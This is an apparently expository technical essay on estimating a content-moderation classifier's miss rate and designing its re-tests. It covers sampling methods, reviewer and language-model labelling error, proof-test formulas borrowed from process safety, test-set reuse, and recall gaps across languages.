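Metrics based on user reports can make a bad classifier look good. Platforms often publish a proactive rate, the share of removed content that they found before any user reported it. Facebook (2021) gave a rate above 97% for hate speech but acknowledged that the rate did not measure what the company was missing. If users report one in ten of the example service's misses, its proactive rate is 9,000 / 9,100, or 98.9%. If recall falls to 0.80, the proactive rate falls only to 97.6%, and if users stop reporting, it rises to 100%.

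### Sampling by score

A service can estimate its misses more precisely with the same number of labels by sampling more heavily where misses are more likely. In stratified sampling, the team divides the passed items into groups by score, samples each group separately and scales each result up to the full group. Suppose the team can label 100,000 items, and 600 of the example service's 1,000 misses are in the top-scoring 1% of passed items, just below the threshold.

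Liu derives the best allocation, which is to sample each item in proportion to the square root of its chance of being harmful. An item in the top 1% is about 148 times as likely to be harmful as one in the rest, so the team should sample that group about 12 times as densely:

| | Top-scoring 1% | Other 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Passed items per day | 99,410 | 9,841,640 |
| Misses among them | 600 | 400 |
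| Labels | 10,900 | 89,100 |
| Misses found, on average | 66 | 3.6 |
| Items that each found miss represents | 9 | 110 |
| Standard error, in misses | 74 | 210 |

The combined standard error is √(74² + 210²), or about 223 misses, which is 22% of the total. A simple random sample of 100,000 would have a relative standard error of about 32%. The stratified sample contains about 70 misses and the simple one 10, yet the error shrinks by less than a third. Almost all the remaining error comes from the confident misses, the harmful items that the classifier scored low. The team finds three or four of them, and finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate by 110 misses. Stratification is still worthwhile, because a simple random sample would need about 200,000 labels for the same precision.

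*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google paid for, works through a hypothetical day in which 4,000 labels are divided among five groups of views. The lowest-risk group still needed 2,098 of the labels, although only 0.05% of its views were of harmful videos. The standard error was 0.054 percentage points on an overall harmful view rate of 0.20%, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. Splitting the views into more groups reduced the standard error only to 0.052.

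Sorting the items by another model's score is a better way to reduce the error. According to Barnett, YouTube uses a classifier designed to flag items broadly. The example service can use its independent backup classifier, which should give high scores to some of the main classifier's confident misses. If the backup's top 1% contained 900 of the 1,000 misses, the same 100,000 labels would reduce the relative standard error to about 13%. The service would have to run the backup on all passed items, or at least on a large random subset.

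Importance sampling gives every item its own chance of selection. The team weights each label by the inverse of that chance so oversampled items don't distort the estimate. Pinterest makes an item's chance proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. In production, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many harmful items this way as by sampling on views alone.

The researchers also show how the method can go wrong. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power produced a sample that was 20% harmful items, but made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score. A few low-scoring items carried such large weights that they dominated every estimate. A drifting score did much less damage. When the researchers degraded the score severely, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimates remained accurate.

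That result depends on every item having some chance of being selected. A team that finds no misses among low-scoring items for a few months may be tempted to stop sampling them, but Liu expects content from people evading the classifier to end up among those items. Liu's safeguard is to draw between 10% and 50% of the sample without regard to the score. At 20%, for example, no item can get more than five times the weight it would have in a simple random sample.

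The usual confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails for these designs when the sample from a group contains only a few misses. If the sample from the low-scoring group happens to contain none, the formula treats the whole group as clean. YouTube avoids this by using a stratified version of the Wilson interval, which adds a small artificial count to each group.

### Reviewer error

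The calculations so far assume that the labels are right. If reviewers wrongly labelled 0.1% of harmless items as harmful, a sample of 10,000 passed items would contain about ten of these errors and one true miss. The service would then estimate about 10,900 misses a day and a recall of 0.45 instead of the true 0.90, and the owner would start emergency measures.

Reviewers distort the estimate less when they overlook harmful items than when they mark harmless ones as harmful. If they overlook 10% of harmful items, the estimated number of classifier misses falls by 10%, and estimated recall rises only from 0.90 to 0.91. Dobi and colleagues give the general formula for the measured share of harmful items as rθ + f(1 − θ), where θ is the true share, r is the share of harmful items that reviewers recognise and f is their false-positive rate. When θ is tiny, the measured share depends mostly on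 f.

Reviewing every hit a second time takes little work, because only about 11 items in 10,000 need it. If the second reviewer's mistakes were independent of the first's, nearly all ten false hits would disappear. But reviewers tend to misjudge the same borderline posts. If the second reviewer repeats one mistake in five, two false hits remain for each true miss, and the estimated recall is still only 0.75. The later checks have to remove 99 of every 100 mistakes to get the false hits down to a tenth of the true ones, and that probably requires review by the people who wrote the policy. Meta may have two people label a sample and a third settle disagreements.

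In a stratified sample, the experts should start with the low-scoring hits, because each false hit there adds 110 nonexistent misses to the estimate, compared with 9 in the top group. Second review can't recover harmful items that the first reviewer passed. Reviewers who see one harmful item in 10,000 may stop looking closely, so this sample should also include the items with known answers that the standard puts into the review queue.

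The alternative is to correct the result statistically afterwards, using θ = (measured share − f) / (r − f). This works well when f is small compared with the measured share. But the example service would need a very precise estimate of f. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 380,000 correctly labelled harmless items, and even then the corrected number of misses could be between 0 and 2,000.

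### Labelling by language models

Language models have made large samples affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that their system labels over a million items a day, at about 95% less per label than human review. At that rate the 950,000 labels for a 20% interval are a day's work. The quality of those labels is less settled. Pinterest tested several labellers on items that its policy experts had already judged and compared each with a single trained reviewer. The differences are in percentage points:

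| Labeller | Recall, policy A | False-positive rate, policy A | Recall, policy B | False-positive rate, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model calls | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

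A majority of three model calls came close to the single reviewer, but the individual models differed widely from one another. The table implies that the single reviewer's false-positive rate on policy A was at least 2.7%, since a rate can't fall below zero. The test items probably included more borderline cases than ordinary traffic, but 0.1% still looks optimistic for an unaided reviewer.

A sensible approach is to have the model screen the sample and people check its hits. If a model with a false-positive rate of 0.5% labels 950,000 passed items, it produces about 4,750 false hits and at most 96 true ones, so people need to check fewer than 5,000 items.

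If the labelling model overlooks the same harmful items as the classifier, it will mark the classifier's misses as harmless, which is a common-cause failure between a barrier and its test. If it recognised only half of the misses, the service would measure 500 a day and report a recall of 0.95. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its policies, and the example service should similarly choose a labelling model that shares no base model with its classifier. The service can also test the labelling model on known misses, including those that users reported, and count how many it recognises.

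The labeller also needs checking over time, because its vendor may update it. Pinterest fixes the model version where possible, sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and retests the labeller on a set of expert-labelled items, which *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) calls a golden set. Even with cheap labels, Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, found it too slow and costly to label samples for every variant in every product experiment. Pinterest therefore estimates prevalence in experiments from the classifier's scores, which carries its own risks when the classifier drifts.

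### Counting items and counting views

The example so far has counted each missed item once, however many people saw it. Large platforms usually measure prevalence by views instead. Meta's stated reason is that a post may reach a million people or nobody. YouTube has a similar measure, the Violative View Rate, which it estimates by having reviewers judge a sample of viewed videos.

The two counts can differ greatly. Suppose the example service's passed items get an average of 100 views each, or 994 million in all. Ten of the 1,000 missed items get 100,000 views each, and the other 990 get 50 each. Harmful content then makes up 0.01% of passed items but 0.11% of views, and the ten items account for 95% of those harmful views. If a reviewer removed each of the ten at 10,000 views, under the standard's compensating measure, harmful views would fall by 86%, although the classifier would still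 have missed 1,000 items.

View-weighted prevalence is therefore the better measure of what users experience, but it can't replace recall in the standard. Blocked items get no views, so nobody knows how many views the classifier prevented. Prevalence also depends on how much harmful content people post. Meta reports that violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% of views in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. It attributes the increase to real-world events, but the prevalence figures can't show whether the classifiers also got worse.

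Changes in measurement can also move the figure. Adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta also announced on that page that later reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence. On Facebook, measured nudity then fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement, but some of the fall could come from the new measurement method.

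Widening the policy also raises the measured rate. YouTube recorded a slight increase in its Violative View Rate after tightening its gambling rules in 2025, and Google's *Transparency Report* says to expect a rise whenever the guidelines cover something new. When the example service changes its policy or its reviewers, it should label part of one sample under both the old and the new policy, or with both the old and the new reviewers, to separate the effect of that change from a real change in how much harmful content gets through.

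Differences in coverage make comparisons between platforms even less reliable. Snap reports a rate of about 0.01% of views for the second half of 2025, while the quarterly rates for YouTube in Barnett ranged from 0.17% to 0.20% in 2020 and early 2021. YouTube leaves out spam and live streams, and Meta leaves out private messages and reports each type of harm separately. YouTube also states that its 95% intervals do not allow for reviewer error. For a rate of 0.18%, the published margin of plus or minus 0.01 points covers only sampling error. If reviewers wrongly labelled one harmless video in 1,000, they would raise the measured rate by ten times that margin.

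## Designing a re-test and working out what it can find

The example standard calls for a re-test every three months, but a re-test can miss a breach. It may contain no items of the kind the classifier now gets wrong, or too few to reveal the fall in recall. The breach then lasts until a more thorough test finds it. The time a classifier spends below its standard therefore depends on both the coverage of its tests and the interval between them. Process engineers have a short formula that combines the two.

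### The average PFD with a perfect test

Suppose a component develops hidden failures at a constant rate of λ per year, and a perfect test finds and removes every failure at the end of each interval τ. At time t after a test, the chance that the component has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises from 0 just after one test to about λτ just before the next, so its average over the interval is

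average PFD ≈ λτ/2

Green and Bell (2017) reach the same result in *Proof Testing* by assuming that a failure occurs, on average, halfway through the interval and so stays hidden for τ/2. They use the approximation only when λτ is below 0.1.

The average PFD is also the share of time that the component spends in a failed state. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with an average PFD of 0.0027, or about 118 hours of downtime in five years.

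### Adding imperfect tests

According to HSE, PFD calculations typically assume that the proof test reveals every hidden failure. To drop that assumption, Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, divide the failure rate in two. If the coverage is C, the regular test can reveal failures that occur at a rate of Cλ, and these stay hidden for τ/2 on average. The rest occur at a rate of (1 − C)λ and stay hidden until a full test, for T/2 on average, where T is the interval between full tests. Adding the two parts gives

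average PFD ≈ C·λ·τ/2 + (1 − C)·λ·T/2

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* applies this to a shutdown valve at a plant that stops only every four years. A full test has to wait for the stop, but the crew can move the valve a short way and back while the plant is running. The failure rates are for illustration only:

| Failure | Rate per year | Does the partial test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The solenoid that should release the valve fails to vent | 0.005 | Yes |
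| The valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| The valve does not close fully, or leaks | 0.001 | No |
| Other, unknown failures | 0.006 | No |
| Total | 0.016 | |

With only the four-yearly test, the average PFD is 0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032. Partial tests every three months reduce it to 0.009 × 0.25/2 + 0.007 × 4/2, or about 0.015. The partial test covers about 56% of failures (0.009/0.016) and more than halves the PFD. More frequent partial tests would reduce it only slightly more. Even if the crew moved the valve every hour, the PFD would still be about 0.014, because only the full test can reveal the remaining failures.

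Without any full test, the PFD keeps growing. In an example by Green and Bell, a component gets only a yearly test for ten years. At 50% coverage, its average PFD is 5.5 times as high as with a perfect test, and even at 90% coverage, nearly twice as high.

### The formula applied to a classifier

Suppose the example classifier has 0.4 hidden breaches a year, or two in five years. Its quarterly re-test has a coverage of 60%, and a full yearly audit finds the other breaches. The two terms are then:

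- Breaches that the re-test can reveal: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25/2 = 0.03
- Breaches that only the audit can reveal: 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.08

The classifier therefore spends about 11% of the time below standard, or 40 days a year. With a perfect quarterly re-test, it would spend 0.4 × 0.25/2 = 5% of the time below standard, or 18 days. If recall during a breach is 0.80, the service misses an extra 1,000 harmful items a day, which adds up to about 40,000 a year with the imperfect re-test and 18,000 with a perfect one.

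Daily re-tests with the same coverage would still leave the classifier below standard 8% of the time. Quarterly re-tests with 80% coverage would give the same result. For a team that already tests every quarter, broadening the test is probably a better use of time than testing more often.

The 11% is not strictly a PFD. HSE restricts the formula to equipment that has to act no more than about once a year, so that a test has a good chance of finding a failure before an emergency occurs. The example classifier receives a harmful item every nine seconds, so harmful items always reach the failed classifier before a test finds the failure. The 11% is still valid as the share of time the classifier spends in a failed state, but it doesn't mean that 11% of harmful items get through.

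### Which assumptions fail

The formula assumes that a component either works or has failed. Lundteigen's textbook chapter *Reliability Analysis* notes that the usual diagrams for these calculations allow only those two states, although more elaborate models can add degraded ones. A classifier is always in between. Treating any recall below the floor as a failure makes the formula usable, but then a recall of 0.84, at which the example service would miss 1,600 items a day, counts the same as a recall of 0.50, at which it would miss 5,000.

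A constant failure rate is also unrealistic. It implies that a breach is equally likely in any month, whereas classifier breaches probably cluster around vendor updates, policy changes and elections. Lundteigen separates random hardware failures, such as those from corrosion, from systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do and end only when someone changes the system. Nearly all of a classifier's failures are systematic. For example, a classifier that misses a new insult will keep missing it until someone updates the system. Engineers often include systematic failures in the rate anyway, because they seldom remove the causes completely. The rate of 0.4 a year is therefore a reasonable average for planning, but it does not predict how many breaches will occur in a particular quarter.

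The formula also assumes that every test leaves the component as good as new. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Testing and Maintenance* includes faults introduced by the test or the repair among the reasons tests are imperfect. Similarly, retraining a classifier on one type of harm can lower its recall on another. Repairs also take time, which adds the failure rate multiplied by the repair time to the total. If retraining takes a month and the service has no compensating measures, this adds 0.4/12, or about 3 percentage points, bringing the total to about 14%.

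The yearly audit will miss some breaches too. Suppose neither the re-test nor the audit finds 10% of breaches. Over five years, the average time below standard would be 3% + 6% + 10% = 19%, and more than half of it would come from the breaches that both miss.

The mathematical approximation matters much less. The audit term in the example has a λT of 0.16, which is above Green and Bell's limit, but the exact calculation gives 10.3% instead of the formula's 11%. The formula is good enough for comparing test plans, provided nobody treats the result as a measurement.

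### What a re-test should contain

In its guidance on control systems, HSE asks for tests under the conditions expected in a real emergency, and for end-to-end tests at suitable intervals. For a classifier, this means testing on current traffic and following each item from upload to final decision. No single set of items can do both, so a full re-test needs five parts:

| Part | What it reveals | What it can miss |
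|---|---|---|
| Frozen regression set: the same labelled items every time | A model or threshold change that lowers recall on familiar harm | Any change in traffic |
| Fresh live samples | Falling recall on current traffic | Rare harms and very recent falls |
| Seeded items sent through the whole production path | Uploads that bypass the classifier, a wrong threshold in the live code, reviewer mistakes | Harms missing from the seeded items |
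| New harm types | Gaps between the current policy and what the model learned | Harms nobody has noticed yet |
| Expert adversarial testing | Weaknesses a determined person could exploit | How often people exploit them |

In the example, the quarterly re-test consists of the frozen set, the live samples, the seeded items and the existing list of evasion tricks. The yearly audit adds the new harm types and the expert testing, which take the most skilled labour.

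The frozen set is the cheapest part and the easiest to overrate, since an unchanged result gives no information about current traffic.

The live samples only partly fill that gap. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) describes periodic tests as snapshots that can miss short-lived changes and may not represent the periods before and after. The paper recommends them only when both the data and the model are stable, but its advice is for models that keep learning from a stream of labelled data. A content service has to pay for most of its labels, so it still needs periodic tests even though its classifier drifts, with fresh samples each time and some form of monitoring in between.

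Seeded items should enter through the same upload routes as users' posts. A test on a separate route can miss faults in the real one, as happens with valves. *The effect of partial stroke testing on the reliability of safety valves* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2007) reports that a partial test run through the plant's own safety system exercises more of the equipment than a vendor's separate test package does. Sending items straight to the classifier vendor's test address likewise skips the service's own code, so the test would miss a wrong threshold there.

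A re-test can only be so realistic. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that nobody would want to test an offshore fire detector by starting a fire. The service must keep seeded items from reaching viewers even when the classifier misses them, so it has to stop each one just after the decision to publish, which leaves publication itself untested. Some material is illegal to possess, so the service will need a lawful substitute or a specialist partner to test for it.

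To cover new harm types, the policy team can list every policy change since the last re-test and write or collect test items for each. User reports and recent news can also supply items. The people who wrote each new rule should label the items for it, since ordinary reviewers may not yet apply it consistently.

Expert adversarial testing is necessary because attackers adapt to whatever a fixed test set omits. The owner should give the testers roughly the same number of hours each time, or a longer list of weaknesses may only reflect more effort. The testing can reveal weaknesses, but the owner can't use it to estimate the miss rate on live traffic, because the testers deliberately choose the hardest items.

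Green and Bell say a proof-test record should show the condition of the equipment both as found and as left. For a classifier, the as-found result is the recall before anyone adjusts the threshold. If the team records only the recall after the adjustment, the record will omit any breach the re-test found, and the estimated breach rate will be too low.

Green and Bell also require calibrated test equipment. If an instrument proves faulty, the crew has to recheck everything tested with it since its last good calibration. A re-test depends on its labels in the same way, so if the team finds that reviewers misread part of the policy, it should relabel the samples in earlier re-tests that used those reviewers' labels.

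### Estimating coverage from past incidents

The 60% in the example is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. For valves, Rausand and Lundteigen estimate coverage in six steps. The analyst studies how the test works, looks for faults in the test equipment, scores how far its readings can be trusted, judges what share of each type of failure it can reveal, finds how common each type is, and combines the results:

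coverage = trust in the readings × sum of (share revealed × share of all failures)

In their example, a partial test finds every valve that fails to start moving, 70% of those that close too slowly and none of those that leak when closed. Given how common each type of failure is, the test finds about 65% of these failures overall. Multiplying this coverage by 0.89, a score for how far the readings can be trusted, lowers it to 58%.

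A classifier team can do something similar with past incidents. At 0.4 breaches a year, the example classifier would need 50 years to supply 20 of them, so the team would have to include smaller falls in recall and incidents at other services. Suppose it collects 20 and works out which ones the quarterly re-test would have revealed:

| Cause | Incidents | Revealed by the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | 5 | 5 |
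| Wrong threshold, or uploads bypassing the classifier | 4 | 4 |
| Change in ordinary traffic | 4 | 2 |
| New type of harm | 4 | 0 |
| Evasion | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

The estimated coverage is 12/20, or 60%. With so few incidents, the 95% interval is about 36% to 81%, so the time below standard could be from 8% to 15%.

The team should use the re-test as it stood before each incident, because people usually add the missed items to the test set afterwards, and a re-test that contains those items would appear to reveal nearly everything. Even then, the estimate is likely to be too high, because the record includes only the incidents somebody discovered, and the team can't correct for that.

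A more serious problem is that coverage changes when the mix of failures changes. Lundteigen and Rausand (2007) calculated coverage for shutdown gate valves on platforms, using a handbook of failure records pooled by oil companies. The records from 1993 to 1996 gave a coverage of 96%, while those from 1988 to 1992 gave 27%. Both calculations made the same assumptions about which failures the test could reveal, so the difference came from the mix of recorded failures. For the subsea valves in their study, they settled on about 62%, with several warnings about the data. If coverage is this uncertain for a gate valve, a classifier's owner should work with a range and recalculate it after every new incident.

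The team can also plant faults in a copy of the production system, such as a raised threshold or disconnected image scoring, and check whether the re-test reveals them. This avoids waiting for real incidents but covers only faults that somebody has thought of.

### Reused and leaked test sets

Harmful test items are expensive to find and label, so teams tend to reuse them. Reuse is fairly safe as long as the results don't influence the next version of the classifier. *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022) gives the standard bound for that case. If a team tests k versions on the same n items, the chance that any measured error rate is wrong by more than ε is at most

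2k·exp(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 harmful items and an ε of 0.05, the bound is 1.3% for one version and 27% for 20 versions. The bound no longer applies once developers use earlier results to design the next version. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing a test set this way can easily produce a model that fits the peculiarities of that set.

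Training on a test set is the most direct way to spoil it. Suppose the example classifier's recall has dropped to 0.80, and it misses 50 of 250 test items. An engineer adds the 50 misses to the training data, and the new version catches 40 of them. Measured recall on the same set is now 240/250, or 0.96, but recall on live traffic may have barely changed.

Choosing between versions has a milder effect. Suppose ten versions all have a true recall of 0.85, and the team tests each on the same 250 items and keeps the highest scorer. If their errors were independent, that version would score about 0.885 on average. Similar models tend to miss the same items, which makes the gain smaller, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* argues.

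That paper, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), also summarises the best evidence that the danger of reusing test sets is exaggerated. Researchers built new versions of two heavily used image-recognition test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and retested published models on them. They found little or no overfitting, and models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones.

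The models kept their order on the new sets, but their scores were generally lower. That result is less reassuring for a safety classifier than for a research ranking, because a performance standard sets an absolute floor. A drop that affects every model equally can still turn a pass into a breach. The image sets also contain thousands of items, while a re-test may have only a few hundred harmful ones.

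Limiting what developers learn from each test reduces the risk. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), the developer gets only a coarse result, such as pass or fail. Each pass or fail leads to one of two next versions, so four rounds allow at most 15 possible versions (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). The tester can then set the pass marks to limit the total chance of ever approving an unacceptable version. Splitting a 5% chance equally among the 15 would make each test very strict, and the paper describes less wasteful ways to divide it. The method is designed for small test sets, which makes it more relevant here than methods that need a lot of data.

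The example service could simply keep two test sets. Engineers may study every item in the open set, while the independent verifier holds a sealed set and reports only whether the classifier passed. Once anyone outside the verifier's team sees the result for a sealed item, that item moves to the open set and a new one replaces it. The contract should also forbid the vendor from training on test items, because a vendor that hosts the classifier receives a copy of each one. If recall is 0.92 on the old sealed items but 0.84 on new items of the same kinds, the team should suspect a leak or a change in the harm itself, and rely on the lower figure until it finds the cause.

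### How many harmful items to test

The frozen and seeded sets consist of items already known to be harmful, so the team can measure recall on them directly. The team still has to work out how many items it needs to tell a recall of 0.90 from one of 0.85.

With n items, measured recall varies around the true recall p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The team wants an alarm level that meets two conditions:

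- A classifier with a recall of 0.90 falls below it only 5% of the time. The level is then 0.90 − 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10/n).
- A classifier with a recall of 0.85 falls below it 80% of the time, which statisticians call a power of 80%. The level is then 0.85 + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15/n).

Setting the two levels equal gives

√n = (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357)/0.05 ≈ 15.9

so n is about 250. The team would expect 25 misses at a recall of 0.90 and 37 or 38 at a recall of 0.85, and would raise the alarm at 33.

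This test treats the classifier as fine until the evidence shows otherwise, but the example standard requires evidence that it is fine. Reversing the two conditions raises the number of items needed to about 280, of which the classifier may miss at most 32. Even then, a classifier with a true recall of 0.90 would be left unproven in one re-test out of five.

Smaller falls need much larger sets:

| Fall in recall to detect, starting from 0.90 | Harmful items needed |
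|---|---|
| To 0.80 | 70 |
| To 0.85 | 250 |
| To 0.87 | 670 |
| To 0.88 | 1,470 |

Sample size also limits what a re-test can detect. A set of 250 items detects a fall to 0.80 more than 99 times in 100, but it misses a fall to 0.85 one time in five, even if the items represent the harm perfectly. Each group with its own floor needs 250 items to reach these detection rates, so five harm types with separate floors need about 1,250 items in all.

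The calculation treats the items as independent, but 250 slightly cropped copies of the same meme provide little more information than one copy. The source of the items matters even more, because if the team collects them from posts that the classifier flagged, it will flag nearly all of them again and its recall will look close to 1. The items should come from random samples, user reports, the backup classifier or expert writers, and the team should record the source of each one.

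## Testing each language the classifier serves

The example service's recall of 0.90 is an average over all the languages its users write in. Suppose 95% of the harmful items are in a few large languages, where recall is 0.92, and the rest are in smaller ones, where it is 0.50. Overall recall is then 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.50, or 0.899, so the low recall in the smaller languages can't be seen from the average.

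| | Harmful items per day | Recall | Misses per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large languages | 9,500 | 0.92 | 760 |
| Smaller languages | 500 | 0.50 | 250 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.899 | 1,010 |

A harmful item in a smaller language is about six times as likely to get through. Even if the classifier stopped catching anything in those languages, overall recall would be 0.874, still above the floor of 0.85. The quarterly sample of passed items would not help much, because only three or four of its roughly 14 misses would be in the smaller languages.

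### Why recall differs between languages

Most safety classifiers learn mainly from English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open safety classifier, warns that such a model can do well on English tests and much worse in other languages, because it was not trained to separate safe from unsafe content in them.

More labelled data may not be enough to make a classifier work well in a language. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested public hate-speech models on 20,000 random tweets from a single day in 2022 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Across the 12 samples, performance had no significant relation to the amount of labelled data. It was better where published datasets covered the groups that people actually attack (a correlation of 0.76). The targets varied between samples, and political hate made up 66% of the hate in the German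 sample but was absent from the Arabic one. Twelve samples are too few to establish the cause, but they suggest that a large dataset is of limited use if it covers the wrong targets.

Slang and dialect cause similar problems within one language. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a classifier for Singapore, gives examples of unsafe posts in Singlish, the local colloquial English, that OpenAI's moderation model did not flag.

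Many people also type their language in Latin letters. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model separately on Bangla script and on romanised Bangla. The version trained on Bangla script had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 87 out of 100 on Bangla script and 39 on the same prompts in Latin letters. The version trained on Latin letters scored 80 on Latin letters and 45 on Bangla script.

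Some users mix languages within a sentence. One example in *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a Hindi–English dataset, starts in romanised Hindi, spells the English word "office" in Hindi script and ends with "will be an issue". Mixed text needs its own test because a model's accuracy on it can differ from its accuracy on other text. *PolyRoute* (2026) tests how models sort ordinary requests in twelve languages. One model, built from an English one, correctly sorted 96% of mixed-language requests but only 74% of those in native scripts.

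Some services send each language to a separate model, so errors in language identification also affect recall. Suppose a Bangla model has a recall of 0.90, but the language detector mistakes 15% of harmful Bangla posts for another language, and that language's model catches only 40% of them. Recall for Bangla is then 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.40, or 0.825. The Bangla model would pass its own test even though overall recall for Bangla was below the floor. Test items therefore have to go through the language detector first.

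### Recent evaluations

The Bangla study also tested existing guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot and its answers. Two other recent evaluations cover more languages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) compared English with seven Southeast Asian languages. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) based its test items on the AI regulations and policy documents of 13 jurisdictions.

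| Evaluation | Languages | Test items | Measure | Gap found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasawong and colleagues | English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese | Translations edited by fluent speakers; prompts by native speakers | Area under the precision–recall curve, out of 100 | On average 5.7 points below English on translated prompts and 6.1 on native ones |
| Kabir and colleagues | Bangla in three written forms | Mostly translated or adapted; romanised by machine | Miss rate | IndicGuard: 30% in Bangla script, 63% romanised. PolyGuard: 33% and 60% |
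| Zhao and colleagues | 13 language settings, including English | Written by language models in each language | Recall, all languages together | PolyGuard: 0.67 on direct requests, 0.21 on requests disguised as official inquiries |

The models behind the Southeast Asian averages differ widely. On the translated prompts, Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 93.9 in English and 90.4 in the other languages, while its successor, Llama Guard 4, scored 92.6 and 84.6. A service that upgraded would have lost about one point in English and six in the other languages. Like AUC, this measure doesn't give the recall at the threshold a service uses.

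In contrast to the Bangla results, *IndicGuard* (2026), the developers' own paper on one of the tested models, reports an F1 gap of only about 0.01 between English and ten Indian languages on its own test data. Both results can be correct, since the test items and measures differ, and a model can handle standard Bangla script well without having learned to read romanised Bangla. Some of the misses may also reflect a stricter definition of harm, because Kabir and colleagues count insults as unsafe, but they used the same definition for both scripts, so it can't explain why the miss rate doubled. They also did not check the machine romanisation by hand.

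The paper's own classifier, trained on all three forms, missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts in each. It would probably do worse in practice, since the training and test prompts came from the same six sources. Most of the safe prompts were also product complaints, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests.

BabelSafe is better evidence of how classifiers handle local rules than of how they handle different languages. OpenAI's moderation model caught at most 1% of BabelSafe's unsafe items, but some of the rules concern how companies develop and deploy AI, which has little to do with the model's categories. Another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-safeguard, received the relevant rule with each item and caught 94% of the direct requests and 72% of the disguised ones. Language models labelled the items, and human annotators agreed with those labels 82% of the time.

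HateDay is older but comes closest to measuring what a service needs to know, because it uses a random sample of real traffic. If reviewers read the 10% of tweets that the best public model scored highest, they would find 70% to 90% of the hateful tweets in most samples, but only 40% in Turkish. The best model for Turkish was Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector that does not officially support the language.

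English is not always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots' own refusals, not classifiers, in ten languages. Of 61 combinations of model and settings, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 that used xAI's Grok. English therefore needs its own test too, and can't simply be used as the standard for the other languages.

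### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms in May 2021

During the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Its Oversight Board later asked for an independent examination, which Meta commissioned from BSR, an organisation of sustainable-business experts. Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen (2022) published the results as *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine*.

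BSR found that Meta wrongly removed some content and left some harmful content up in both Arabic and Hebrew. Relative to the number of speakers, Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content. More harmful Hebrew content stayed up, largely because Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the preceding weeks. BSR named two possible causes of the wrongful Arabic removals for Meta to investigate: the Arabic classifiers may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. On peak days cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta had too few reviewers for either language.

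The review could not determine how large the gaps were because Meta had no data on how much harmful content it failed to remove or how much there was in each country. A random sample of the items the classifier had passed in each language, taken beforehand, would have supplied the missing baseline.

The changes took years, and in its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. One led to a system, launched in November 2024, that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and sends it to moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update includes no error rates from before or after the launch. Meta also dropped a recommendation to track how much hateful content targets each group, citing limited resources.

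### Setting a floor for each language

The owner should first find out which languages the traffic contains. Language-detection software can count them with little effort, but it makes mistakes, as Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge of their own samples. People who read the languages should check a random sample of posts, especially those whose language the software could not identify. Each common written form of a language gets its own entry in the language inventory, so Bangla script and romanised Bangla are listed separately.

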